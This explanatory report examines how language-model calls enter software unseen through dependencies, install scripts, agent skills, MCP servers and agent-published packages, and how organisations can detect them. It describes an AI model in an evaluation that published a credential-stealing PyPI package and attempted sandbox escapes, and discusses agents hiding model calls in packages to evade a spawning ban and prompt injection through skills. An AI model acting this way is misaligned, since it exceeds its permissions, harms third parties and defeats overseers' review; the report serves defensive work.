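# Model calls introduced through third-party dependencies and agent-published packages

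## Why a model call can be missing from the reviewed change

A coding agent is a language model that edits code, runs commands and proposes changes to a software project with little human help. Much of the code it writes relies on packages, which are named, versioned bundles of code that other programs can install. Some packages contain code that makes a model call, which is a request to run a language model on a provider's server or on the local machine. An agent that adds such a package to a project may also add a model call, even if no one involved knows it.

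Missing model calls matter to organisations with a spawning ban, a rule that an agent may not start other agents or model instances without permission. Organisations mostly enforce rules about code at review, when a person reads the diff (the list of changed lines) before the project accepts a change. The reviewer can find a model call in the diff if the agent wrote it, but if the call is inside a package, the diff contains at most the package's name.

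### What a spawning ban forbids

The case for such bans comes from systems in which agents already start other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe sub-agents that keep running, unseen and ungoverned, after someone has shut down the agent that launched them. They also describe an agent that lacks permission to do something and launches a second agent to do it. Attribution also gets harder, because an investigator must reconstruct what happened from several agents' contexts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent delegating part of a task should grant only the access that part requires, but nobody can apply that principle to an unrecorded delegate.

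Reid and colleagues add that an agent can launch a proxy in this way only in systems designed to let agents spawn sub-agents. But a package with its own way to call a model may add that ability to a system that wasn't designed to have it.

"Spawning" is a loose word, though, and a ban could cover at least three quite different things:

- **One model call.** A library sends a customer's message to a model, gets back "complaint" or "enquiry", and carries on.
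- **A loop of calls with tools.** The model's output picks a command, the program runs it, and the result goes into the next call, until the task is done.
- **A full agent.** This has its own instructions, tools and permissions. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes subagents along these lines, as separate agent instances that a main agent can spawn.

Reid and colleagues define an agent as a system that runs a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. By that definition, a rule against "starting other agents" does not cover the message classifier, which has no such loop. The rule does cover a short loop of this kind inside a helper function, even if its author never thought of it as an agent. A rule against starting "model instances" plausibly covers the classifier too.

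The wording determines which checks can work. All three cases can use the same model client, a library for sending model calls, such as a provider's official software kit. Finding a model client among a project's packages shows that the program may be able to call a model, but not whether it asks one question or runs an agent for an hour. An organisation that bans only agents therefore needs a person or tool to check what the surrounding code does with the model's answers.

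A ban on all model calls is easier to check but will prohibit a lot of legitimate work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) reports that coding agents imported `crewai`, a framework for building agents, in 264 of 7,190 Python pull requests to public projects, and OpenAI's client library in 65. Some of those projects presumably build products on language models, so a ban there would need a list of permitted uses.

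The rule should also say whose runs of the code it covers, because the agent may trigger a model call while testing its work, or the call may first happen months later on a customer's machine. A checkable version might read: "No code that the agent adds, directly or through a package, may make a model call during development, testing or production, except for the uses on the approved list." An organisation concerned only with the agent's own session would write a narrower rule and could accept weaker checks on the finished product.

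Settings in the agent's own software do not rule out every model call. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that subagents can by default start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. An administrator can turn this nesting off, or deny the `Agent` tool to stop all delegation to subagents. But these controls apply only to that tool. One of Anthropic's example configurations gives a restricted agent file search and a command line without the `Agent` tool. A program that such an agent runs from the command line can contain a model call, which would not pass through the `Agent` tool.

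### How a line in a manifest becomes running code

A project lists the packages it uses in a manifest file. For JavaScript this is `package.json`, and for Python it is often `requirements.txt`. Each entry has a package name and usually a version range. For example, the Python entry `pandas<2.0` accepts any release of the data library pandas before version 2.0. The packages listed in the project's own manifest are its direct dependencies.

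*YUL* (2026), a paper on a tool that checks agents' choice of packages, describes two ways an agent can add an entry to a manifest file. The agent can write the file directly, or it can run a command such as `npm install react`, which makes the package manager edit the file. If the command gives no version, the package manager installs the latest release from the package's maintainers, so the agent has chosen only the package's name.

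Next, the package manager's resolver chooses exact versions. It looks up each name in a registry, a service that stores and serves packages (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python), and picks a release within the range. That release has its own manifest, which lists more names and ranges, so the resolver repeats the process until it has a version for every package. Packages that are included because another package depends on them are called transitive dependencies, and nobody on the project has to list them.

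The package manager writes the outcome to a lockfile. According to npm's documentation page *package-lock.json*, npm generates this file automatically, the file describes the exact tree of packages, and developers should commit it with their code. An entry includes the package's version, the address it came from and, in npm, an integrity value, which is a hash of the package's contents.

Without a lockfile, the same manifest can produce different programs. In *The package-lock.json guide*, Copes describes a developer who installs a project on Monday. An indirect dependency publishes a compatible update on Tuesday, so a colleague who installs the project on Wednesday gets different code, even though both installations satisfy the manifest. Stricter ranges in the manifest would only partly help. As npm's *package locks* points out, an author can pin a direct dependency to one exact release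 but can't use the manifest to refuse new releases of that dependency's own dependencies.

The package manager then downloads the files and unpacks them on the machine. Some packages have an install script, which runs at this stage. Otherwise the package's code does nothing until the program imports (loads) the package and uses one of its functions. The code then runs as part of the program, ordinarily with the same access to files, network and credentials as the code that the reviewer read.

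### An invoicing program and three packages

Suppose a small company has a program that prints invoices. Customers type their addresses in all sorts of ways, and the company asks a coding agent to tidy them. The agent finds package A, which cleans addresses, and adds it. (The program and the packages are invented.) The change to the manifest looks like this:

```diff
   "dependencies": {
+    "package-a": "^1.4.0",
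     "tax-rates": "^4.0.2"
   }
```

Elsewhere in the diff, one line imports package A and another passes each address to its cleaning function. A reviewer can understand all of this in a minute, and none of it refers to a language model.

The resolver, meanwhile, has found that A needs package B, which interprets loosely written text, and that B needs package C, a model client. The lockfile now has three new entries:

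| Package | What requires it | Accepted range | Version in the lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, address cleaning | The invoicing program | `^1.4.0` | 1.4.2 |
| B, text interpretation | A | `^3.0.0` | 3.0.5 |
| C, model client | B | `^5.1.0` | 5.2.0 |

The model call is in B. When A's ordinary rules cannot parse an address, A passes the text to B. B builds a prompt instructing a model to separate the street, town and postcode, and C sends that prompt to a provider. None of this code is in the company's repository, because projects usually don't commit installed packages and download them again when needed. To see the call, the reviewer would have to open B's published files and read the function that A uses. A test with neatly typed addresses would not trigger the call.

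Whether the agent has broken the spawning ban depends on what the ban covers. If it covers only starting agents, the agent has not broken it, because B sends a model one question and has no loop. If it covers all model calls, the agent has broken it, or will when the first messy address arrives. The reviewer cannot tell whether the ban has been broken from the diff of the manifest and the program alone.

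The lockfile lists C by name, so a reviewer who recognises C as a model client will know to ask why an invoicing program needs one. This works only if someone reads the lockfile and C is a separate package with a recognisable name, which is just one of the forms a call can take. GitHub's *Dependency review* describes a view of submitted changes that includes indirect dependencies from lockfiles, with their release dates, licences, known vulnerabilities and the number of projects that use them. A reviewer cannot learn from these details what a package's code does, so C would raise no alarm if it had a clean record, an acceptable licence and thousands of users. GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request* also warns that the view leaves out dependencies GitHub cannot parse.

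Agents do add model clients openly. Twist and Zhang found 200 Python submissions in which an agent added at least one new dependency. Agents added `openai-agents`, a kit for building agents, in 22 of them, and OpenAI's client library in 21. Those names appear in the manifest, where a reviewer can object. The study excludes lockfiles because they hold many second-hand dependencies that the project does not use explicitly. That is reasonable for a study of what agents choose, but it means the figures don't estimate how often a model client arrives in C's position.

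### An update can add the call with no new manifest line

Suppose the company accepted A last year, when neither A nor B used language models. The reviewer opened both packages and was right to approve them. This spring B's maintainers release version 3.1.0, which sends difficult text to a model through C.

This release can arrive without a change to the invoicing program's manifest. The caret in `^3.0.0` allows later releases up to, but not including, version 4. In a similar example from npm's manual, in the copy that Debian publishes, a manifest lists `^1.1.1`, the newest release is 1.2.2, and the update command installs 1.2.2. According to the manual, the command by default leaves the ranges for direct dependencies in `package.json` unchanged. The invoicing program can also keep the same version of A, because A's manifest already allows the new B.

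The diff a reviewer sees depends on how the project handles its lockfile. If the project doesn't keep one, there may be no diff, and the call arrives with the next fresh installation. If it commits one, the diff shows a new version of B and a new entry for C. The call is harder to spot if C was already present for some harmless reason, or if B contacts the model with its own code, because the lockfile diff may then show only B's new version number, download address and hash.

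Such changes are routine and tend to get little attention. Many projects use bots such as Dependabot and Renovate to propose updates, and *Update from Hell* (2026), a study of upgrades that break things, notes that a project could merge a bot's change automatically if the change were sufficient on its own. The study excluded those cases and looked for updates that had forced people to edit code or tests. A release of B that returns tidier addresses than before would probably be among the excluded cases, because it breaks no test and so gives nobody a reason to look inside it.

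The update also makes it less clear who is responsible for the model call. The agent that chose A last year didn't make or add one. If a bot or a colleague ran the update, a ban that covers only the agent's actions may not apply, even though the finished program behaves exactly as it did in the first version of the example. An organisation that wants to keep model calls out of its software would have to apply the rule to the project as well as to the agent.

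### Innocent and deliberate additions

So far the agent has done nothing deceptive. It needed clean addresses, found a package with a suitable description and did not read the code two levels down. Human developers often do the same, and some evidence suggests that language models readily use third-party code. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, gave six models 112 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Of the 87 distinct libraries in the answers, 47 were third-party. Only two of the six models gave any guidance on installing them. The models date from 2024 and answered without an agent's tools, so the result is a poor guide to current agents' behaviour.

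It is less clear how often agents add dependencies. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 submissions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) drew on the same collection and counted 53,277 dependency changes, including removals and updates, in 33,596 submissions by agents. Its count of additions alone is many times higher than Twist and Zhang's. Twist and Zhang ignored lockfiles and covered only four languages, which may explain part of the gap. Neither study examined whether the agents knew what was inside the packages they picked.

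An agent can also add a package by mistake. *YUL* gives the example of `numpyfast`, a name made up by a model that does not exist on PyPI. An attacker could register the name and publish malicious code under it, possibly including a model call. The agent would then install that code, believing it to be an ordinary numerical library.

In the deliberate case, the agent picks A because B calls a model. Perhaps a second model would make the task easier, but the ban forbids using one. The manifest line, the lockfile entries and the code in B are the same as in the innocent case. The agent's logs might contain some sign of its intention, but the reviewed change need not.

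The checks therefore have to look for the call itself, whatever the agent's motive. Asking the agent to declare any model calls it adds is not enough, because an agent that never opened B won't know about the call, and an agent evading the ban has no reason to be honest. Checking only suspicious packages would miss a popular, well-maintained library that openly adds a model feature in its next release. Motive matters once someone has found the call. If the agent overlooked B, it may need a better list of approved packages. If it chose B to get round the rule, the organisation has reason to re-examine everything else the agent has submitted.

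## Ways a package can call a language model

In the invoicing example, the model ran when a customer typed a messy address, and the lockfile listed a model client that an alert reviewer could have spotted. Some other packages run a model during installation, others run one only while a coding agent is using them as a tool, and several kinds need no model client.

Anyone enforcing a spawning ban needs to know when a call happens, because that determines which checks are active. They also need to know whose credentials it uses, because the call will appear in that account's bills and usage records. The table sorts the forms by timing and credentials and lists where a defender might look first.

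| Form | When the model runs | Whose account usually pays | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model client that the project uses openly | When the program reaches the call | The project's | Diff, lockfile, provider's usage records |
| Library with a hosted model as its default or an option | When the program uses the relevant function | The project's | Lockfile, provider's usage records, errors about missing keys |
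| Plain web request without a client | When the program uses the relevant function | The project's or the package author's | The package's code, network traffic |
| Model on the local machine | When the program uses the relevant function | No provider account | Model files, memory and processor use |
| Install script that starts an AI tool | During installation | The developer's | New processes and files, the tool's own history |
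| Agent skill or plugin | While the agent works | The agent operator's | Skill files, the agent's transcript |
| Tool server that borrows the agent's model | During a tool call | The agent operator's | Messages between the server and the agent's software |
| Tool server that calls a provider itself | During a tool call | The server operator's | The server's own traffic and usage records |

A package can belong in more than one row. A library might use a hosted model by default and a local one if the developer changes a setting.

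### Model clients and hosted defaults

A model client that the project uses openly is the easiest form to review, but the same library can also call a model by default. LlamaIndex, for example, connects language models to collections of documents. Under the instructions for its JavaScript version, *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the developer installs an OpenAI package alongside the main library and names a model in the project's own code, and a reviewer can see both steps. But naming a model is optional, and LlamaIndex uses OpenAI's gpt-4o if none is named.

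With the Python version, listing only `llama-index` in the manifest also installs the OpenAI packages. LlamaIndex's *Installation and Setup* describes `llama-index` as a starter bundle with four parts. One part connects to OpenAI's text models and another to its embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a program can search by meaning. Developers who prefer another provider can install the core library and choose the other parts separately, but some will install the bundle and change the settings. An OpenAI integration in the lockfile is therefore only weak evidence that the program calls OpenAI.

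Mem0 is a library that gives applications a memory of earlier conversations. Its *Open Source Overview* offers users full control over their infrastructure and data, and the default database and history file are on the user's machine. But the default language model is OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and another OpenAI model produces the embeddings. A developer who chose Mem0 to keep everything in-house could easily miss these calls to OpenAI.

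DeepEval is a library for testing applications built on language models. It uses gpt-5.4 by default for all its evaluation metrics, according to DeepEval's *OpenAI*, so a test that relies on those metrics makes its own model calls. If a project installed DeepEval only on developers' machines and test servers, the finished product would make none of these calls, but a ban on model calls that covers testing would still apply.

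The agent-building framework Agno uses OpenAI models by default for both agents and embeddings. Its makers tell users that this is why they may be asked for an OpenAI key even if they never configured OpenAI. Setting the agent's model to Google's Gemini doesn't change the default embedding model. A reviewer who saw Gemini in the diff might reasonably assume that the project used only Google's models, while its document search sent text to OpenAI.

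A ban should also specify whether embeddings count as model calls. A program that requests embeddings sends text to a provider's model, even though that model generates no text in return.

All these libraries call OpenAI through the customer's own account, so each needs an API key, a secret code that identifies the account. Without a key the call fails, often with an error. Running a program in an environment with no provider keys can therefore reveal a default model call that nobody knew about, if the run reaches the function that makes the call.

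However, removing the key from the environment may not be enough. DeepEval loads `.env.local` and `.env`, where developers often keep keys, as soon as a program imports it. Many projects also have a key for an approved use of the same provider. If an unapproved package finds that key, its calls go on the same bill as the approved ones. Giving each program its own key would make the extra usage easier to notice.

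Searching a project for model names is less useful. LlamaIndex's Python instructions give gpt-3.5-turbo as the default, while its JavaScript instructions give gpt-4o, and a library's maintainers can change a default in any release. The model may also be set outside the repository. Mem0 can run as a separate server, and an administrator can change that server's model with an environment variable. The application then contacts the company's Mem0 server, which contacts the provider, so someone who watched only the application's traffic would see an internal connection. The server keeps an audit log of requests, which would be a better place to look.

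### Requests without a client, and local models

A model client builds a web request containing a prompt and an API key, sends it to the provider and unpacks the answer. A package can do this without a client, using the general web functions that come with its programming language. Package authors may have ordinary reasons for doing so, such as supporting several providers or avoiding another dependency that needs updates.

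The lockfile of a project that uses such a package lists no model client. The evidence is in the package's code, which needs a prompt and an address to send it to. The code may contain the provider's full address or read it from a setting when the program starts. If the address is in a setting, someone reading the code can tell that it sends text somewhere but needs the setting to find out where.

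The package can send the text to its author's server instead of a model provider, and that server can call the model with the author's key. The company then needs no provider key and gets no provider bill. Its network records show a connection to the author's domain, which could equally be for a spelling checker or a licence check. The company can't tell from the installed code or its own traffic whether a model produced the answer. It may find out from the author's documentation or by asking the author.

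A count of the npm or PyPI packages that depend on a known model client would miss every package that sends its own requests to a model. It would also include packages whose users never turn the model feature on.

Some packages use a model on the same machine. LlamaIndex, for example, documents how to use Ollama, a program that runs language models locally. Once the developer has installed and started Ollama, the library sends its prompts there instead of to a provider. Other packages load a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into the program's own process, so they don't need a second program.

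For a local call, the customer pays for hardware and electricity but doesn't pay a provider. Removing provider keys or blocking providers' addresses with a firewall won't prevent it. A defender can look for the model's weights, which often take up gigabytes of disk space, and for heavy use of memory or the graphics processor while the program runs. Network records may show the original download, but it could have happened months earlier for an approved purpose, because a package added today can use a model already on the machine.

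### Install scripts and the Nx compromise

The calls described so far happen only when a program uses the package. An install script can call a model before anyone has run the program or its tests. If the developer has installed an AI command-line tool and signed in to it, the script can call the model through that tool, without containing a model client or a key.

Attackers tried this in August 2025 with Nx, a set of JavaScript build tools installed about six million times a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, an account from the Nx team, the malicious releases ran an install script that searched the user's system for sensitive data. The script also tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and it uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. Strumpflohner describes only an attempt, so it is unclear on how many machines the script succeeded in calling a model.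 Any successful call presumably used the developer's own account with the AI provider.

Strumpflohner puts the exposure at four hours. The maintainers' security advisory, listed in the public vulnerability database OSV as *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), has a more detailed timeline. The first malicious releases appeared at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on 26 August, and npm removed the main packages at 10:44 p.m. Two smaller packages, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, almost twelve hours after their release.

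Some victims had no project that used Nx. They had an Nx extension for VS Code, and certain versions of it installed the newest Nx release whenever the editor started, to check its version number. Opening the editor that evening could therefore run the malicious script without any manifest change to review. The advisory also lists AI agents and transitive dependencies among the less obvious ways a machine might have installed the package.

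The script left several traces:

- a repository on the victim's GitHub account with `s1ngularity-repository` in its name
- a file at `/tmp/inventory.txt` that listed files on the machine
- a new line in the shell's startup files that would shut the computer down if the user entered a password.

GitHub removed or hid many of the repositories, so the advisory also recommends checking the account's security log, which should still list the repository's creation. These traces show that the malicious script ran. To confirm the model call itself, a defender would have to check the AI tool's session history or the provider's usage records for activity at the time of the installation.

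This form is hard to detect from a list of packages. Nx is a build tool, and neither its name nor its usual purpose suggests a model call. A reviewer who searched the lockfile for model clients would not have flagged the malicious versions.

### A release of Cline that installed another agent

Cline is a coding agent that runs in an editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line package. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the release contained an install script that put OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

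The Cline team compared the release with the previous legitimate one. Every file, including the main program, was byte-for-byte identical except the package's own `package.json`, which had a new version number and the install script. Someone who tested Cline after the update would have noticed no change in its behaviour. To find the problem, they would have had to read `package.json` or check what else was now on the machine.

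Installing an agent doesn't start it. Rizwan describes an unwanted installation but reports no model call by OpenClaw, so the incident alone would not breach a ban on starting agents. However, the script installed OpenClaw globally, which made it available outside any single project. A coding agent with command-line access could then start OpenClaw without adding a package, and the later code change would not show that OpenClaw had run.

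OpenClaw also would not have had its own entry in a project's lockfile, because the script installed it separately and it was not a declared dependency of Cline. It would mainly show up among the machine's globally installed packages. Rizwan tells users to remove it separately after they update Cline, which suggests that updating alone leaves it in place.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the incident affected everyone who installed version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line package during those eight hours, but not people who used only Cline's add-ons for VS Code and JetBrains editors. An organisation checking for exposure can therefore start with the machines that installed the package in that period.

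Cline rated the harm as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. The security advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), likewise calls it non-malicious. That is a sensible judgement about malware, but an organisation with a spawning ban also needs to know whether a package installs an unapproved agent, which a scanner that looks only for malicious code could miss.

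### Agent skills and plugins

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. A plugin is an add-on for the agent's software and may contain skills, tools or settings. People share and install both, as they do packages, but often without using npm or PyPI. When that happens, the project's manifest and lockfile don't list them.

A skill can cause a model call without containing any code. For example, a code-review skill might tell the agent to get a second opinion from another model. The agent might then start a subagent or run a command-line AI tool. A program that searches for model clients would find none in the skill, because the request is an ordinary English sentence. Blocking the agent's built-in subagent tool would not stop it from running the command-line tool.

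The author of that skill may have meant well, but a malicious author could put the same request among useful instructions, or include a harmlessly named script that contacts a model. Such a request would be a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that gets a model to do something its user did not ask for. Skills are especially convenient for prompt injection because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in them. A malicious skill could also have the agent install a package, which might then call a model in any of the ways above.

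The agent's operator normally pays for calls that the agent makes on a skill's instructions, and on the bill those calls can look like the rest of the agent's work. The transcript is more informative and may show which skill the agent loaded, which commands it ran and whether it started a subagent. If a script makes the call, the transcript may show only that the agent ran the script, and a reviewer would have to open the file to find the call.

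A skill in the project's repository goes through review like any other file, although reviewers may read it as documentation. If a developer keeps the skill in a personal folder instead, it can affect every project on that machine without appearing in any project's diffs.

### MCP servers and the agent's own model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server provides the tools, and the host is the application the agent runs in. Some servers are packages that the host starts on the developer's machine, while others run on someone else's computers.

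A server can use the host's model through a feature called sampling, which Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) specifies. When the agent calls a tool on the server, the server can return a request containing a prompt instead of finishing the job. The host runs its model on the prompt and calls the tool again with the answer attached, after which the server can finish. The agent's request for one tool therefore includes a second model call.

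A Model Context Protocol server can request a model call without its own API key. The host holds the key and chooses the model, according to *Sampling*, the manual for the protocol's TypeScript software kit. The host's operator therefore pays for a prompt that the server's author wrote.

Sampling can involve repeated model calls and tool use. The server may include tools in its request, including tools it hasn't shown to the agent. If the model picks one, the server runs it and sends the result back in another request, repeating this as many times as necessary. This matches the definition of an agent that Reid and colleagues use, a loop of planning, acting and observing. A single tool call can therefore contain a complete agent, and a ban on starting agents would cover it. The specification recommends a limit on the number of rounds but doesn't require one.

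The protocol also recommends that a person be able to refuse each request and that the host let users read and edit the prompts. Because these are only recommendations, a host can follow the protocol and still approve every request automatically. An auditor therefore needs to check how the particular host behaves.

Of all the forms here, sampling gives the host the best view of the call. The whole prompt passes through the host, and the response includes the model's name. The messages contain the label `sampling/createMessage`, so an auditor can search for them if the host keeps logs. A host must also declare that it supports sampling, and declare separately if it supports sampling with tools. An organisation could choose a host that declares neither. Servers connected to that host would then have to work without a model or find another one.

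The protocol's maintainers deprecated sampling in the version of 28 July 2026. New software should not adopt it, but it stays in the specification for at least another twelve months. Van Gent (2026) gives the reasons in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*: sampling is complicated to build, few hosts support it, and servers can contact a model provider directly. He also expects security to improve, because sampling lets a server put prompts into the host's model and possibly extract data through it.

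The replacement for sampling makes a spawning ban harder to enforce. The software kit's manual advises authors to add a provider's model client to the server and use their own key. The host then handles an ordinary tool call and result, and has no prompt to inspect or model request to refuse. Van Gent's argument still holds for the host's own model and data, and since few hosts supported sampling, few organisations will lose a check they were using. But organisations that want to know about nested model calls will have to inspect the server itself.

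If the server runs locally, the customer can inspect its package and network traffic. They may have to look outside the project to find it, because a server started from the host's own configuration may not appear in the project's manifest or lockfile. If the server runs elsewhere, the customer can observe only its inputs and outputs, and has to rely on the operator to disclose any model calls in between.

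## When an agent publishes the package itself

In the cases discussed so far, someone other than the coding agent wrote the package. But an agent that can write an invoicing program can also write a package, publish it and add it to the program's manifest.

An agent may have an ordinary reason to publish a package. Suppose the company with the invoicing program also has a delivery program, and both need clean addresses. Developers often move shared code into a package, and a coding agent might well suggest it. If the agent writes the address cleaner in the invoicing repository, the diff could contain 200 new lines, including any model call. If it publishes the same code as package D, the diff contains only a manifest line, a lockfile entry and the few lines that use D.

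Package D is harder to judge than package A was. The reviewer could learn a little about A from its other users and earlier releases, but D has neither, and its description comes from the agent that wrote the change. An agent that picked A might not have known about the model call two levels down. The agent is less likely to be unaware of a call in D, although a different session of the agent may have written the package and left the current session no record of its contents.

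The agent also writes the version range `^1.0.0` in the invoicing program's manifest and decides what goes into version 1.1.0 of D, which that range accepts. A reviewer could open version 1.0.0, find only address rules and approve the change, and a week later the agent could release 1.1.0 with a model call in it. The manifest would stay the same, as it did when B's maintainers released their update. But unlike B's maintainers, who had never heard of the invoicing program, the agent works on both the package and the program that will install it.

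### Where the agent can publish

| Route | What the agent needs | What the program's diff shows | How the code can change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | An account on the registry | A name and version range | A new release within the range |
| Private registry | Write access to the company's registry | A name and version range | A new release or, on some registries, a replaced version |
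| Direct reference to a repository | Write access to a repository that the installer can reach | The repository's address, perhaps with a branch, tag or commit | A new commit on the branch, or a moved tag |

The public registries npm and PyPI don't let an author replace a published file, so changed code normally gets a new version number. Anyone can download the package, so security companies can scan it, and an auditor can open it months later unless the registry has removed it.

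Many companies also run a private registry for internal packages. An agent may have permission to publish there because it maintains some of those packages, and colleagues may trust an internal name more than an unfamiliar public one. Outside scanners never check these packages. Some registry software can let publishers replace an existing version, so the same name and version number may refer to different code at different times. A hash in the lockfile would expose the replacement, because the new file wouldn't match it.

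Both npm and pip, Python's usual package installer, can also install a package straight from a Git repository. The agent then doesn't need a registry account at all. The manifest line might look like this:

```diff
+    "package-d": "github:example-company/package-d#main",
```

Here `main` is a branch, and its contents change with every new commit. A tag such as `v1.0.0` can also change, because anyone with sufficient access to the repository can move it to another commit. Only a full commit hash identifies one exact set of files. The reviewer at least has an address to follow, which a bare package name doesn't provide.

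### The Mythos 5 package on PyPI

In 2026 a model completed every step of publishing a package on a real public registry. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) gave the first account. Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve secret information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment, which was built by an outside company, Irregular, had left access open.

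During the exercise, the model found setup instructions for the fictional company's developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model registered the name and published malicious code under it, expecting the company's machines to install the package.

The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. According to Anthropic, PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically. Anthropic learned of the incident only when it reviewed 141,006 old evaluation runs, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models.

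*Incident 1628* (AI Incident Database, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed when the incident happened. A date would help organisations search their installation records, but they can also search for the package's name. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, identifies the package as `mlflow-ui` and credits the identification to a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the web.

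The case shows that an agent can publish a package without help, including registering the account, a step that might have seemed likely to stop it. It doesn't show an agent hiding a model call, because the package collected credentials and the model never added it to a project that a person was reviewing.

The two incidents in the previous section are also not examples of an agent publishing its own package to conceal a model call. In the Nx compromise, an attacker had tampered with an established package, and the Cline release made no reported model call. The risk is therefore inferred from how packages work.

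### Anthropic's revised account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment in the models. The model apparently mistook the real internet for part of the simulation, as its prompt had encouraged it to do. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then concluded that the registry was simulated.

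Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation on 9 September, in a longer assessment. It now thinks that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let the model continue. It also regrets basing strong claims about the model's beliefs on what the model wrote about them.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of actions from the original run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated about 1% of them as real in its reasoning. Anthropic also replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model more often mentioned that it might be real but acted much as before. It gave up the original upload route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a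 simulated registry in 22% of the replays.

The assessment also changes some of the facts:

- The model published three versions of the package and was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.
- Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. The number is therefore poor evidence of how many ordinary developers would have installed the package.
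- The package was online for less than an hour. The assessment first gave about 90 minutes, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.

Registration took up most of the run. The model reached the real internet by its 30th action and had decided to upload a package by its 69th, but it published nothing until about its 1,400th. In between, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. An agent with a publishing credential already on its machine would not have faced these obstacles.

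To see whether other models would behave similarly, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and tested each model on it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system also counted as severely harmful, so these figures are not rates of package publication.

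Anthropic gives several reasons to be careful with the percentages. An automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often models face an impossible task and unclear permissions in real work. And whenever the two newer models did something severely harmful, they had correctly stated that the environment was fake.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for malware, but a related test suggests that some models may try to cross other boundaries even in ordinary use. In ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not complete inside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A spawning ban can also keep an agent from finishing its task.

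Both accounts are Anthropic's own. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. Until METR reports its findings, the explanation of why the model acted as it did rests on Anthropic's analysis. Anthropic now regularly includes package publication in its testing. It added the simulated exercise to the assessment's pre-release tests, and the system card for the later Mythos 5.2 has a section on publishing harmful content to public registries, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

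### Invented package names

The Mythos 5 incident depended on instructions that named a package nobody had registered. The same problem arises when a language model invents a package name such as `numpyfast`, which an attacker can then register. Some security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names that the models recommended. At least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models did not exist. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers also took a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times, and 43% of those names appeared every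 time. An attacker can therefore ask a model the kinds of questions developers ask and register the invented names that keep appearing.

Coding agents now use newer models, so these percentages are not an estimate of today's rate. Agents can also run the installation themselves. If the package name doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent can correct its mistake. But the agent gets no error if an attacker has registered the name, because the installation succeeds.

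Checking that the package exists is therefore not enough. The check would block an unregistered name, but it would pass the same name once an attacker had published a package under it. The date of the first release is more useful. If a supposedly standard library first appeared last week, a reviewer has good reason to inspect its code. The date would also expose a package that the agent published during its own task.

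Names on private registries can cause similar trouble. When pip searches both a public and a private registry, it gives neither priority and normally picks the highest compatible version. An outsider who learns the name of an internal package could publish a package on PyPI with the same name and a higher version number, and the company's machines might install that instead. The company can prevent this by having pip search only the private registry, which can also supply approved public packages.

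### Keeping publication out of the agent's hands

The most direct control is to give agents no credentials for publishing. An administrator needs to check environment variables, configuration files in the developer's home folder and the build system's stored secrets for npm and PyPI publishing tokens, and keep those tokens out of the agent's environment. Read-only credentials are enough to install private packages.

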